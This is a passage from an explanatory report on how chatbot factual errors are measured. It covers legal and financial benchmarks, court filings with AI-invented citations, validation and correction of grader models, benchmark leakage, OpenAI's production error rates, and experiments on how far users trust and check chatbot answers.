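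Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. A panel of three judges marks each criterion, and the work is also checked against the task's documents. A *material hallucination*, an invention that matters to the task, cancels all credit, even if the work meets every criterion. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in lawyers' preferences among outputs.

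Four imaginary memoranda show what each marking rule can detect:

| Memorandum | Average over the criteria | All criteria required | All criteria required, no material hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all 57 criteria | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Meets all 57 and invents a contract clause | 100% | Pass | Fail |
| Misses one criterion | 98% | Fail | Fail |
| Misses 27 criteria | 53% | Fail | Fail |

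Averaging cannot distinguish the sound memorandum from the one with the invented clause, because no criterion covers a clause that does not exist. The strict rule fails the memorandum with the invented clause, but it also gives no credit to one that a lawyer could repair in five minutes. Tasks with long rubrics are also harder to pass under this rule, just as long replies are harder to pass under a strict grounding test. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 57 only 32% of the time.

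The strict pass rate is the relevant figure if a client will receive the memorandum without further checks. If a lawyer will revise it first, the share of criteria met is a better guide to how much work is left. Vals AI, which runs Harvey's test separately, also publishes this share. Its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis because the two use different software and grading. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing version 1.1 with version 1.0.

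Judges have to use their own judgement to decide whether an error is "material". An invented clause that blocks the sale is clearly material, and a misspelt street name is not, but a wrong date might be either. The judges' decision matters more under the strict rule than under averaging, because a single error ruled material can change the result from full credit to none.

### Court filings with invented citations

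Courts have their own version of the strict rule. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an amended court rule from one American state that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who used chatbots have repeatedly failed these two checks, which are the first to make of any citation.

The lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of the court decisions that deal with such failures. It has grown quickly:

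| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which adds that courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025. The legal software company Vaquill reported the October count, which includes 1,492 U.S. cases.

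These numbers show that courts often have to deal with the problem, but they are not an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with some where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. It leaves out mere allegations and cannot include invented citations that no one noticed.

The list also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, or about 0.02% of 10 million. The count therefore doesn't show whether a lawyer using AI today is more likely to file an invented citation than one who used it in 2024.

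The tripling since December has several possible causes. More lawyers may be using AI, judges and opponents may be checking citations more often, or courts may be more willing to mention the subject in their decisions. Better models could even be producing fewer fabrications per filing while the total rises. Comparisons between countries and products have the same problem, since a chatbot that appears in many court orders may simply have many users.

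The database is better suited to questions about the cases themselves. For example, Pfefferkorn used it in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to examine which lawyers had submitted such filings. The results still cover only lawyers who were caught, and a large firm with staff to check citations may catch its mistakes before a judge does.

To measure an error rate, someone has to choose the questions and mark every answer. Varun Magesh and others did this for legal research tools in a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools search a database of real law before they answer, so access to genuine sources does not prevent hallucinations, though the products have since changed.

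### Finance: every figure, rule and deadline

In September 2026 the British company Saturn published a test of how well language models answer financial questions. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, on subjects including mortgages, student loans, pensions and inheritance tax. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The 17 models still in use failed 57% of the time on average.

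| Group of answers | Failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Easiest questions | 46% |
| Hard questions (several parts, with interacting tax rules) | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

The marking rule explains part of the results. A model that got each of ten required items right 92% of the time would get all ten right, and so pass, only 43% of the time, which is the average Saturn found. The models are recent, so their age does not explain the results.

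Many of the failed answers were incomplete, though the headline of Randall's article calls them wrong. Of the failures, 18.4% lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together these make up about 32 in every 100 answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or between three and four answers in 100, and outdated guidance for 2.3%, or about one in 100. If Saturn put each failure in a single category, at most about 25 answers in 100 failed mainly for a reason other than incompleteness.

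An omission can do as much harm as a falsehood. Someone who misses a tax deadline because a chatbot did not mention it has to pay the penalty. But the strict rule treats an omitted deadline and an invented rule alike, and they call for different precautions. A user can ask "Is there a deadline?" but is unlikely to question a rule that sounds right. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* gives the example of a model that told a graduate to pause student loan repayments by moving abroad, which could increase them.

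Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. This commercial interest is a reason to have someone else check the questions and marking, but it isn't evidence that the results are false.

The alternative to the chatbot also matters. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes research that simulated the lifetimes of people who followed an AI's advice and people who did not. Overall, those who followed it ended up with more savings. Some of the advice was still poor. After a job loss, for instance, the AI recommended spending cuts that the researchers thought too harsh and did not suggest using emergency savings. An answer can fail a professional's checklist and still leave someone better off than no advice. The simulation can't show whether this is true of the answers Saturn failed, because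 it used different questions.

### What the same fault costs under each scheme

| Scheme | Who set the standard | What one grave error does | What one small omission does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Public broadcasters | Puts the reply among the 45% | Counts only as "some issues" |
| HealthBench | Physicians working with OpenAI | Deducts up to 10 points | Loses the points for that criterion |
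| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Harvey's legal experts, with Artificial Analysis | Cancels all credit | Cancels all credit if a criterion covers it |
| Saturn | Saturn's own team | Fails the answer | Fails the answer if the item was required |

Of the four, the EBU and BBC scheme comes closest to how an editor would judge an article, because it separates serious faults from minor ones and does not let strengths elsewhere cancel a serious fault. However, its single total can count a missing link the same as a false claim about the law. HealthBench preserves differences in quality between replies but can hide a dangerous one. A hospital or law firm could combine the approaches by failing any reply with a serious error and scoring the rest by points, as in the paracetamol rubric with a compulsory criterion.

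All four organisations that set the standards have a commercial or institutional interest in how chatbots perform, so the safest results to rely on are those that outsiders can check. One example is the EBU and BBC's counts for each criterion, in which Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors.

The schemes also deal differently with disagreement among experts. The EBU and BBC's project teams settled doubtful ratings by comparing similar cases and consulting the journalist. LAB-AA uses three judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's mistake but doesn't help when another firm's lawyers would reject the criterion itself. Saturn's five runs per question account for variation in the models' answers but not in expert opinion. When professionals disagree about the right advice, such as how far to cut spending after losing a job, a pass shows only that the answer matched the view of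 whoever wrote the rubric.

Changes in the facts are easier to handle if someone plans for them. The EBU and BBC dated every reply and told the journalists to judge it by the facts of that day. A rubric for tax or medicine needs the same treatment, or it will go out of date as the paracetamol answer key did. The models change too. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, days before the report came out.

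## Checking the scorer and estimating errors in real use

Grader models produced many of the scores in the earlier sections. A grader that fails good answers or passes bad ones can distort a model's score. Testers can measure these mistakes and correct the score by having people mark a sample of the same answers. Even a perfectly graded test covers only the questions its designers chose, so to estimate how often a chatbot misinforms its users, testers also have to sample what those users ask.

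### Comparing a grader with people

To validate a grader, a tester has people and the grader independently mark the same few hundred replies, then counts how often they agree. The tester should count agreement on good and bad replies separately, because if most replies are good, a grader that approves nearly everything will agree with people most of the time.

Cheng and colleagues tested several graders for the Grounding part of the FACTS suite on 320 replies that people had already marked. Their percentages imply that people accepted 252 and rejected 68.

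| Grader | Good replies passed (of 252) | Bad replies caught (of 68) | Agreement with people | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original instructions | 249 | 10 | 80.9% | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised instructions | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, revised instructions | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| A program that passes everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people most often but missed 58 of the 68 bad replies. *Macro F1* shows this weakness because it averages two F-scores, one for how well the grader identifies good replies and one for how well it identifies bad ones. Cheng and colleagues used this measure to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as graders, and they average the two graders' marks.

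These graders still make many mistakes, passing only 78% of the good replies on average. If they are equally strict in the actual test, a model whose replies were all properly grounded would score about 78%. The best Grounding score in December 2025 was 74.2%, so grader error may account for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

### What the validation says about close rankings

In the Multimodal part of FACTS, a grader checks replies for coverage of the essential facts and for contradictions. For coverage, people and the grader each recorded the percentage of essential facts in every reply. The rank correlation between their percentages was 0.64, where 1 means both put the replies in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Cheng and colleagues then converted the percentages into passes and fails.

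| | Coverage | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Good cases passed | 64.2% | 82.3% |
| Bad cases caught | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Macro F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |

The coverage grader failed more than a third of the cases that people passed. If it did this equally often for every model, it would distort the scores but keep the ranking. The validation doesn't show whether the rate is the same across models. Suppose two models each cover the essential facts in 60% of their replies, but the grader passes 64% of those replies for the first model and 70% for the second, perhaps because the second uses clearer headings. The second model's coverage score would be 3.6 points higher, even though both cover the facts equally often.

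The top three Multimodal scores were closer than that: 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5. Each also has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which seems to cover only the choice of questions, not grader error. The results are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro does better than Grok 4 Fast, which scored 17.7%, but they can't establish which of the top three is best.

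The correlation of 0.64 describes single replies, so it may make the ranking of models look less reliable than it is. A model's score is an average over about 1,500 replies, which largely cancels out random grading mistakes but not mistakes that consistently favour one model.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the tester knows how often a grader is wrong, simple algebra gives a better estimate of the share of bad answers. Let *q* be the share of answers the grader flags, *s* the share of bad answers it catches and *g* the share of good answers it passes. The flagged answers are the bad ones it catches plus the good ones it wrongly fails, so if *t* is the true share of bad answers,

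q = s × t + (1 − g) × (1 − t)

which rearranges to

t = (q − (1 − g)) / (s + g − 1)

If a grader flags 20% of answers, catches 80% of bad ones and passes 90% of good ones, the true rate of bad answers is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 143 would be bad, and the grader would flag 114 of them along with 86 good ones. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

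The formula works only if the people's marks are right, the grader does better than chance, and the values for *s* and *g* are accurate. If the tester estimated *g* from only 100 good answers, the 95% interval for *g* would run from about 84% to 96%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 6% to 21%.

The formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes as often on the new answers as it did on the validation sample, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. The Grounding scores are an example. On average, the two graders passed 42% of the bad replies in the sample, so a model that gave only bad replies should still score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, for which the formula would give a negative share of good replies. The suite also fails replies that do not properly address the request, however well grounded they are, which could explain part of the shortfall. For the rest,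 the graders must have been stricter with o3 than with the replies in the sample. A tester who wants to correct each model's score therefore needs people to mark some replies from each model.

### Faulty answers, long answers and favoured answers

A grader can follow its instructions and still produce a wrong score if the reference answers are wrong. About 3% of the questions in SimpleQA were faulty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) mentions that about 5% of the tasks in an earlier version of its test of long documents had incorrect reference values. If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a fully accurate model can score at most 95%, and a model that scores 97% must have matched some of the wrong answers. These errors matter much more when the best models score over 90% than when they score 40%.

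Length can also raise a score, because a long reply has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric. OpenAI now deducts points from HealthBench scores when replies average more than 2,000 characters, and adds points when they are shorter. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place among five models to last. Its replies average 4,222 characters, and its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9. The other four models keep their relative order.

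Grader models also tend to favour their own writing, according to earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite. To reduce this bias, they use graders from two developers, Google and OpenAI, which halves the effect of one grader's bias but doesn't remove it. If each grader passed 6% too many of its own developer's replies, Google's and OpenAI's models would each gain 3 points over those of Anthropic and xAI, which have no grader on the panel. For the short answers in Parametric, where Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only grader and Gemini models came first and second, the researchers checked the results with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. This is weaker evidence about long answers, because short ones leave little room for style.

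Results can also change when a test is repeated, either because the model writes a different answer or because the grader marks the same answer differently. Averaging several grades, as Cheng and colleagues do with three per reply on Parametric, helps only with the grader's inconsistency. Asking the model each question several times helps with the model's inconsistency, but doesn't make up for having few questions. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions 50 times each and the model gets 60% of the 1,000 replies right. Treating these as 1,000 separate questions gives a margin of 3 points. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the tester has learned about only 20 questions, and the margin is about 21 points. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warns that some of its intervals may be too narrow for this reason.

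Reading the failed answers reveals problems that these calculations don't. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. When OpenAI examined the failures, it found that users had asked for translations of hateful text, which its rules allow. Mistakes in running a test can also go unnoticed for weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company misconfigured HealthBench for that model and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

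### Leaked questions

A model that saw the questions during training can score well without knowing much else about the subject. Comparing scores on public and secret questions is one way to check for this. At the launch of AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991 between their net scores on the two sets. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

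The average difference is needed as well as the correlation, because the correlation would still be close to 1 if a leak had raised every model's score on the public questions by 10 points. The tiny average difference makes a general leak unlikely, provided that the two sets of questions are equally hard.

The comparison cannot rule out that a particular model benefited from leaked questions. If one of the 86 models gained 10 points this way, the average would move by only about 0.1 points. Checking any one model requires looking at its own difference between the sets.

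A developer could also raise its model's scores on both the public and private questions, which would leave no difference between the two sets to detect. It might train the model on many similar questions from the same kinds of sources, or keep the private questions that reach its servers during testing. Version 1.1 also leaves out questions that had become too easy. If leaks had made some public questions easy, removing them would have removed evidence of the leaks. Questions written after a model's release would be a stronger test.

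### Estimating errors in ordinary conversations

These checks make a test score more reliable, but it still doesn't measure how often a model errs in daily use. OpenAI, unlike outsiders, can sample what people ask ChatGPT. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, it selected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and collected the model's replies. A grader model with web access then checked the replies for factual errors. OpenAI reports the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of replies with at least one major error.

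The card charts the overall error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. Aigazine, a secondary source, gives them as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of replies. The card's text is consistent with the first figure, since it puts the rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news, when the model can browse the web. OpenAI's announcement supports the second. It reports that 93.9% of answers were free of errors when the model could search, which means 6.1% had an error, compared with 12% without search. The announcement's figures are for the highest reasoning setting, so people who use a faster setting may see more errors.

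The grader's mistakes matter much more at such low rates. Suppose it catches 60% of false claims. If it never flags a true claim, a measured rate of 0.8% means 1.3% of claims are false. If the grader instead wrongly flags one true claim in 200, the corrected rate is only 0.5%. OpenAI warns that the models that detect errors may make errors themselves. Web access doesn't solve this, because a grader that finds the same mistaken page as the chatbot will probably approve the claim.

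Rates from different dates may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, an earlier chart, shows errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its replies. In the later comparison, as Aigazine reports it, the same model has errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of replies. The rate for claims fell to about a quarter while the rate for replies rose by about half, so the prompts, the grader, the way of counting claims or the model itself must have changed. Comparing GPT-5's earlier 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 makes a fifth as many errors.

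Tests built from real conversations may still misestimate how often errors occur in real use. For some other faults, OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, replaces the last reply with one from the new model and labels it automatically. OpenAI found that the fault rates this method produced for GPT-5.4 differed from those in its actual traffic. GPT-5.5 also appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 under this method, but OpenAI suspects that removing the details caused false alarms. A grader without access to what the user wrote about herself might mistake a true detail for a fabrication.

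### What OpenAI reports for newer models

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has mostly reported improvements on difficult prompts rather than error rates in ordinary use. The table combines figures from OpenAI's system cards, including *GPT-5.6* (2026), with the figure for GPT-5.5 Instant from Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported result |
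|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | Replies with an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Error rates about 60% lower on all three |
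| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged conversations | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |

These reductions cannot be applied to the 5.8% for GPT-5.2, because they were measured on different prompts and against different baseline models. A reduction of 60% could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI says its August figures do not show how common errors are in production, and it expects error rates to be much higher in flagged conversations than in ordinary use.

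Testing on flagged conversations can also exaggerate progress, because a test built from older models' mistakes is likely to be harder for those models, as SimpleQA may have been for GPT-4. The size of this effect in OpenAI's results depends on which models' errors users had flagged.

### From claims to answers

OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer errors per claim, about a quarter more claims per reply would be enough to explain the difference.

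If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a reply with *n* claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At 1% per claim and 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

A user reading a two-page report is therefore much more likely to encounter an error than one who asks for a single date, even if the model is equally accurate on every claim.

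Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name, for example, will get several claims wrong at once. With 1% of claims wrong and 20 claims per reply, the share of replies with an error could be as low as 1%, if every claim in those replies is wrong, or as high as 20%, if no reply contains more than one error. In OpenAI's earlier chart, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per reply and got 4.5% of them wrong. If errors were independent, 29% of replies would contain at least one, but the chart shows 4.8%. Errors occurring together explain some of this difference, but the 4.8% counts only major errors, so the share of replies with any error must be higher.

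### Why the rates differ so much

Claude Fable 5.1 fails to answer 32% of the questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 correctly, journalists found significant issues in 45% of news replies, and GPT-5.2 Thinking reportedly makes a major factual error in 5.8% of its replies to typical prompts. These figures don't conflict, because they don't all measure how often AI is wrong.

| Method | Who chooses the questions | Question it answers |
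|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark | Testers looking for questions that models fail | Which model can recall or find more difficult facts? |
| Professional audit | Members of a profession | How often would a professional find a serious fault? |
| Traffic sample | The users | How often does an ordinary reply contain a factual error? |

The choice of prompts alone can change an error rate severalfold. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that GPT-5 Thinking, with browsing, made errors in 4.5% of its claims on ChatGPT traffic but in only 0.7% to 1.0% on three public sets of prompts for long answers. Without browsing, its rates on the public sets rose to between 1.1% and 3.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The ChatGPT prompts were harder than the public ones, perhaps because real users ask vaguer questions than testers do.

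Much of the gap between the news audit and the traffic sample comes from the definition of failure and the age of the models. The audit's 45% failure rate includes poor sourcing, and only 20% of ChatGPT's replies in the audit had a significant factual error. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, which made major errors on ordinary traffic at a rate of 20.6%, according to OpenAI's chart. The close match may be partly luck, since the prompts and graders differed. But it suggests that journalists and OpenAI's grader reached similar results when they judged the same model on the same kind of fault.

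A traffic sample comes closest to what an average user experiences, but its overall error rate can mislead someone with an unusual question. Suppose 10% of prompts are medical and 20% of replies to them contain a major error, compared with 4% of all other replies. The overall rate would be 5.6%, and a person with a medical question who relied on it would underestimate her risk by more than two thirds.

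## Measuring how far users trust an answer

Researchers have five main instruments for measuring what people believe about a chatbot's answer and what they do with it:

| Instrument | What researchers record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | Attitudes and remembered habits | Differences between groups and changes over the years | What anybody did with a particular answer |
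| Rating of a single answer | A mark for credibility, say from 1 to 7 | Which of two answers people trust more | Whether they trust either one too much |
| Estimate of the chance that an answer is right | A probability | Overconfidence, and whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones | Whether they would act on the answer |
| Decision to check | Searches made and pages opened | How much effort people make before accepting an answer | Why they did or didn't check |
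| Change of mind after advice | Answers before and after the advice | How far the advice changed people's answers | What people do when they have no answer of their own |

Users can report their trust as a rating or as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right, but only the estimate has a correct value to compare it with. If a user rates an answer 5 out of 7 for credibility, nobody can say whether 5 is too high. If she gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being right and 60 of them are, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

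Researchers can get round this by showing people only false answers, so that any trust is too much. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people incorrect information from a supposed health assistant, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, and asked how credible they found it. But without true answers for comparison, researchers can't tell from the ratings whether people could distinguish true answers from false ones, because somebody who never believes a chatbot would get a perfect result.

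Researchers can directly observe whether users check an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people installed a browser extension that recorded every page they opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. One question was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer was already on the screen, and a button beside it opened a web search. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none.

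Such a log is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked. However, people may open a page without reading it, and those who don't check may already know the answer or not care about the ten-pence reward. Yazan and colleagues excluded participants who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, on the grounds that they had made no real effort. That is reasonable, but someone who trusts the chatbot completely would behave the same way, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most reliant users.

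### Answer, advice, answer again

If a student answers "Austin" after a chatbot told her "Austin", she may have relied on the chatbot or already known the answer. The *judge-advisor design*, which psychologists first used to study how people take advice from each other, separates these cases. The participant (the judge) answers a question alone, sees the chatbot's answer (the advice), and then answers again.

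| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Austin | Austin | Appropriate reliance |
| Houston | Austin | Houston | Underreliance |
| Austin | Houston | Houston | Overreliance |
| Austin | Houston | Austin | Appropriate rejection |
| Austin | Austin | Austin | Agreement, which is no evidence of reliance |

The most informative cases are those where the first answer differs from the advice. Counting only these:

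- switching rate = times the person adopted the advice / all cases
- overreliance rate = times the person adopted wrong advice / cases with wrong advice
- underreliance rate = times the person rejected right advice / cases with right advice

For numerical answers, researchers often use the *weight on advice*, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

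Suppose a user guesses that Marie Curie was born in 1877, sees the chatbot's answer of 1867 and settles on 1869. The weight is (1869 − 1877)/(1867 − 1877) = 0.8. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it fully.

The main weakness of the design is that participants answer before they see the chatbot's advice. People usually ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer, and someone who has just committed to one may be reluctant to give it up. The design may therefore understate how much people rely on chatbots in ordinary use. People can also change their minds by thinking again, so a careful experiment includes a control group that answers twice without advice.

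### Following advice equally often, but not equally well

Suppose two groups answer two-option questions, and researchers take 100 cases from each group in which the participant's first answer differed from the chatbot's. The chatbot was right in 50 of each group's cases and wrong in the other 50.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
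| Switching rate | 60% | 60% |
| Overreliance rate | 30% | 60% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of followed advice that was wrong | 25% | 50% |
| Final answers that were right | 80% | 50% |

Both groups followed the advice 60 times. Group A raised its accuracy from 50% to 80% because it mostly followed the chatbot when the chatbot was right. Group B gained nothing because it followed right and wrong advice equally often. A researcher who reported only the switching rate would correctly conclude that the groups relied on the chatbot equally, but would leave out what matters most to the users, which is whether the advice made their answers more accurate. The average weight on advice has the same fault, according to earlier work cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

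Palod and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were right. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw arguments for and against each one. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call *false trust*, was 47.3% in the first group and 40.9% in the second. With 25 people in each group and eight problems per person, each group accepted only about 115 answers. The margin of error on the 6-point difference is therefore about 13 points, so chance could easily explain it.

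False trust also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If the chatbot in the invented example were right in 90 of the 100 cases and both groups kept their habits, the share of followed advice that was wrong would fall to 10% for Group B and under 4% for Group A. Group B would look much improved even though its users were no better at spotting errors. The overreliance and underreliance rates would not change, so they are better for comparing users of different chatbots. Palod and colleagues reduced the problem by making half of the AI's answers wrong.

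### What users think a model knows

A model can hold information about how likely its answer is to be right, but readers see only its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of that information reaches readers. Each of 301 native English speakers in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer was right.

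The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants never saw these numbers. In the researchers' illustration, a model has 46% confidence in an answer that a reader considers 95% likely to be right.

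Steyvers and colleagues then compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely users' confidence and the model's confidence match its actual accuracy, which they measured with the expected calibration error. Users' error was much larger for all three models, mostly because they thought the models more accurate than they were. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured it by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance:

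| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

If GPT-3.5 gave one right answer and one wrong answer, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one about 75% of the time, while a user's confidence would be higher for the right one about 59% of the time. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than other users.

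The discrimination gap is the stronger of the two findings. To cover every level of confidence, Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. Participants who had seen chatbots do better on such questions would have seemed overconfident in this study, though their expectations may have been reasonable elsewhere. Those expectations don't explain why participants rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones.

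In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the models, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies.

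People gave lower probabilities to answers that began with "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of matching this wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two happened to match, and both gaps narrowed. But this is a simulation, because each participant saw a mix of all three levels of certainty, regardless of the model's confidence. If a chatbot said "I am not sure" only when it was likely to be wrong, users might learn to take the phrase more seriously.

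The doubts weren't always sensible, either. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. They hadn't answered beforehand, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model changed their minds. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but did not make their own answers more accurate, because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't supply the right one. Such wording would help more in ordinary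 life, where users can look up an answer they doubt.

All three models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current chatbots. The effect of length may have changed less, since it depends on how people read as well as on what models write.

### What the surveys asked

The most widely quoted figure on reliance is that 66% of employees use AI output without verifying it. It comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

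Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information" at work. Among respondents, 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The last two groups add up to 66%. Ryser and colleagues restate this as 66% of employees relying on the output of language models without verifying its accuracy, which makes even occasional lapses sound habitual. The question also covered AI in general, not only language models.

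Another question in the same survey gives almost the opposite impression. When asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% of employees said most of the time or always. If both questions went to the same people, at least 22% (66 + 56 − 100) usually verify output but have also relied on it at some time without evaluating it. These answers are compatible, but the impression readers get of the workforce could depend on which figure is reported.

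To measure trust, Gillespie and colleagues asked "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?", on a scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. They found that 46% were willing, 19% were neutral and 35% were unwilling, and they described the last two groups, 54% in total, as "wary". In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, the share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, while more employees were using them.

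More recent surveys also show both growing chatbot use and unease about AI among Americans. In a survey conducted on 17–23 February 2026, about half of adults used chatbots and roughly one in four used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share of users at 49%, up from 33% in 2024. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the survey covered 5,119 adults and that 40% of them expected AI to harm society. Pew Research Center (2026) also surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June and found that those who got health information from chatbots generally considered it useful.

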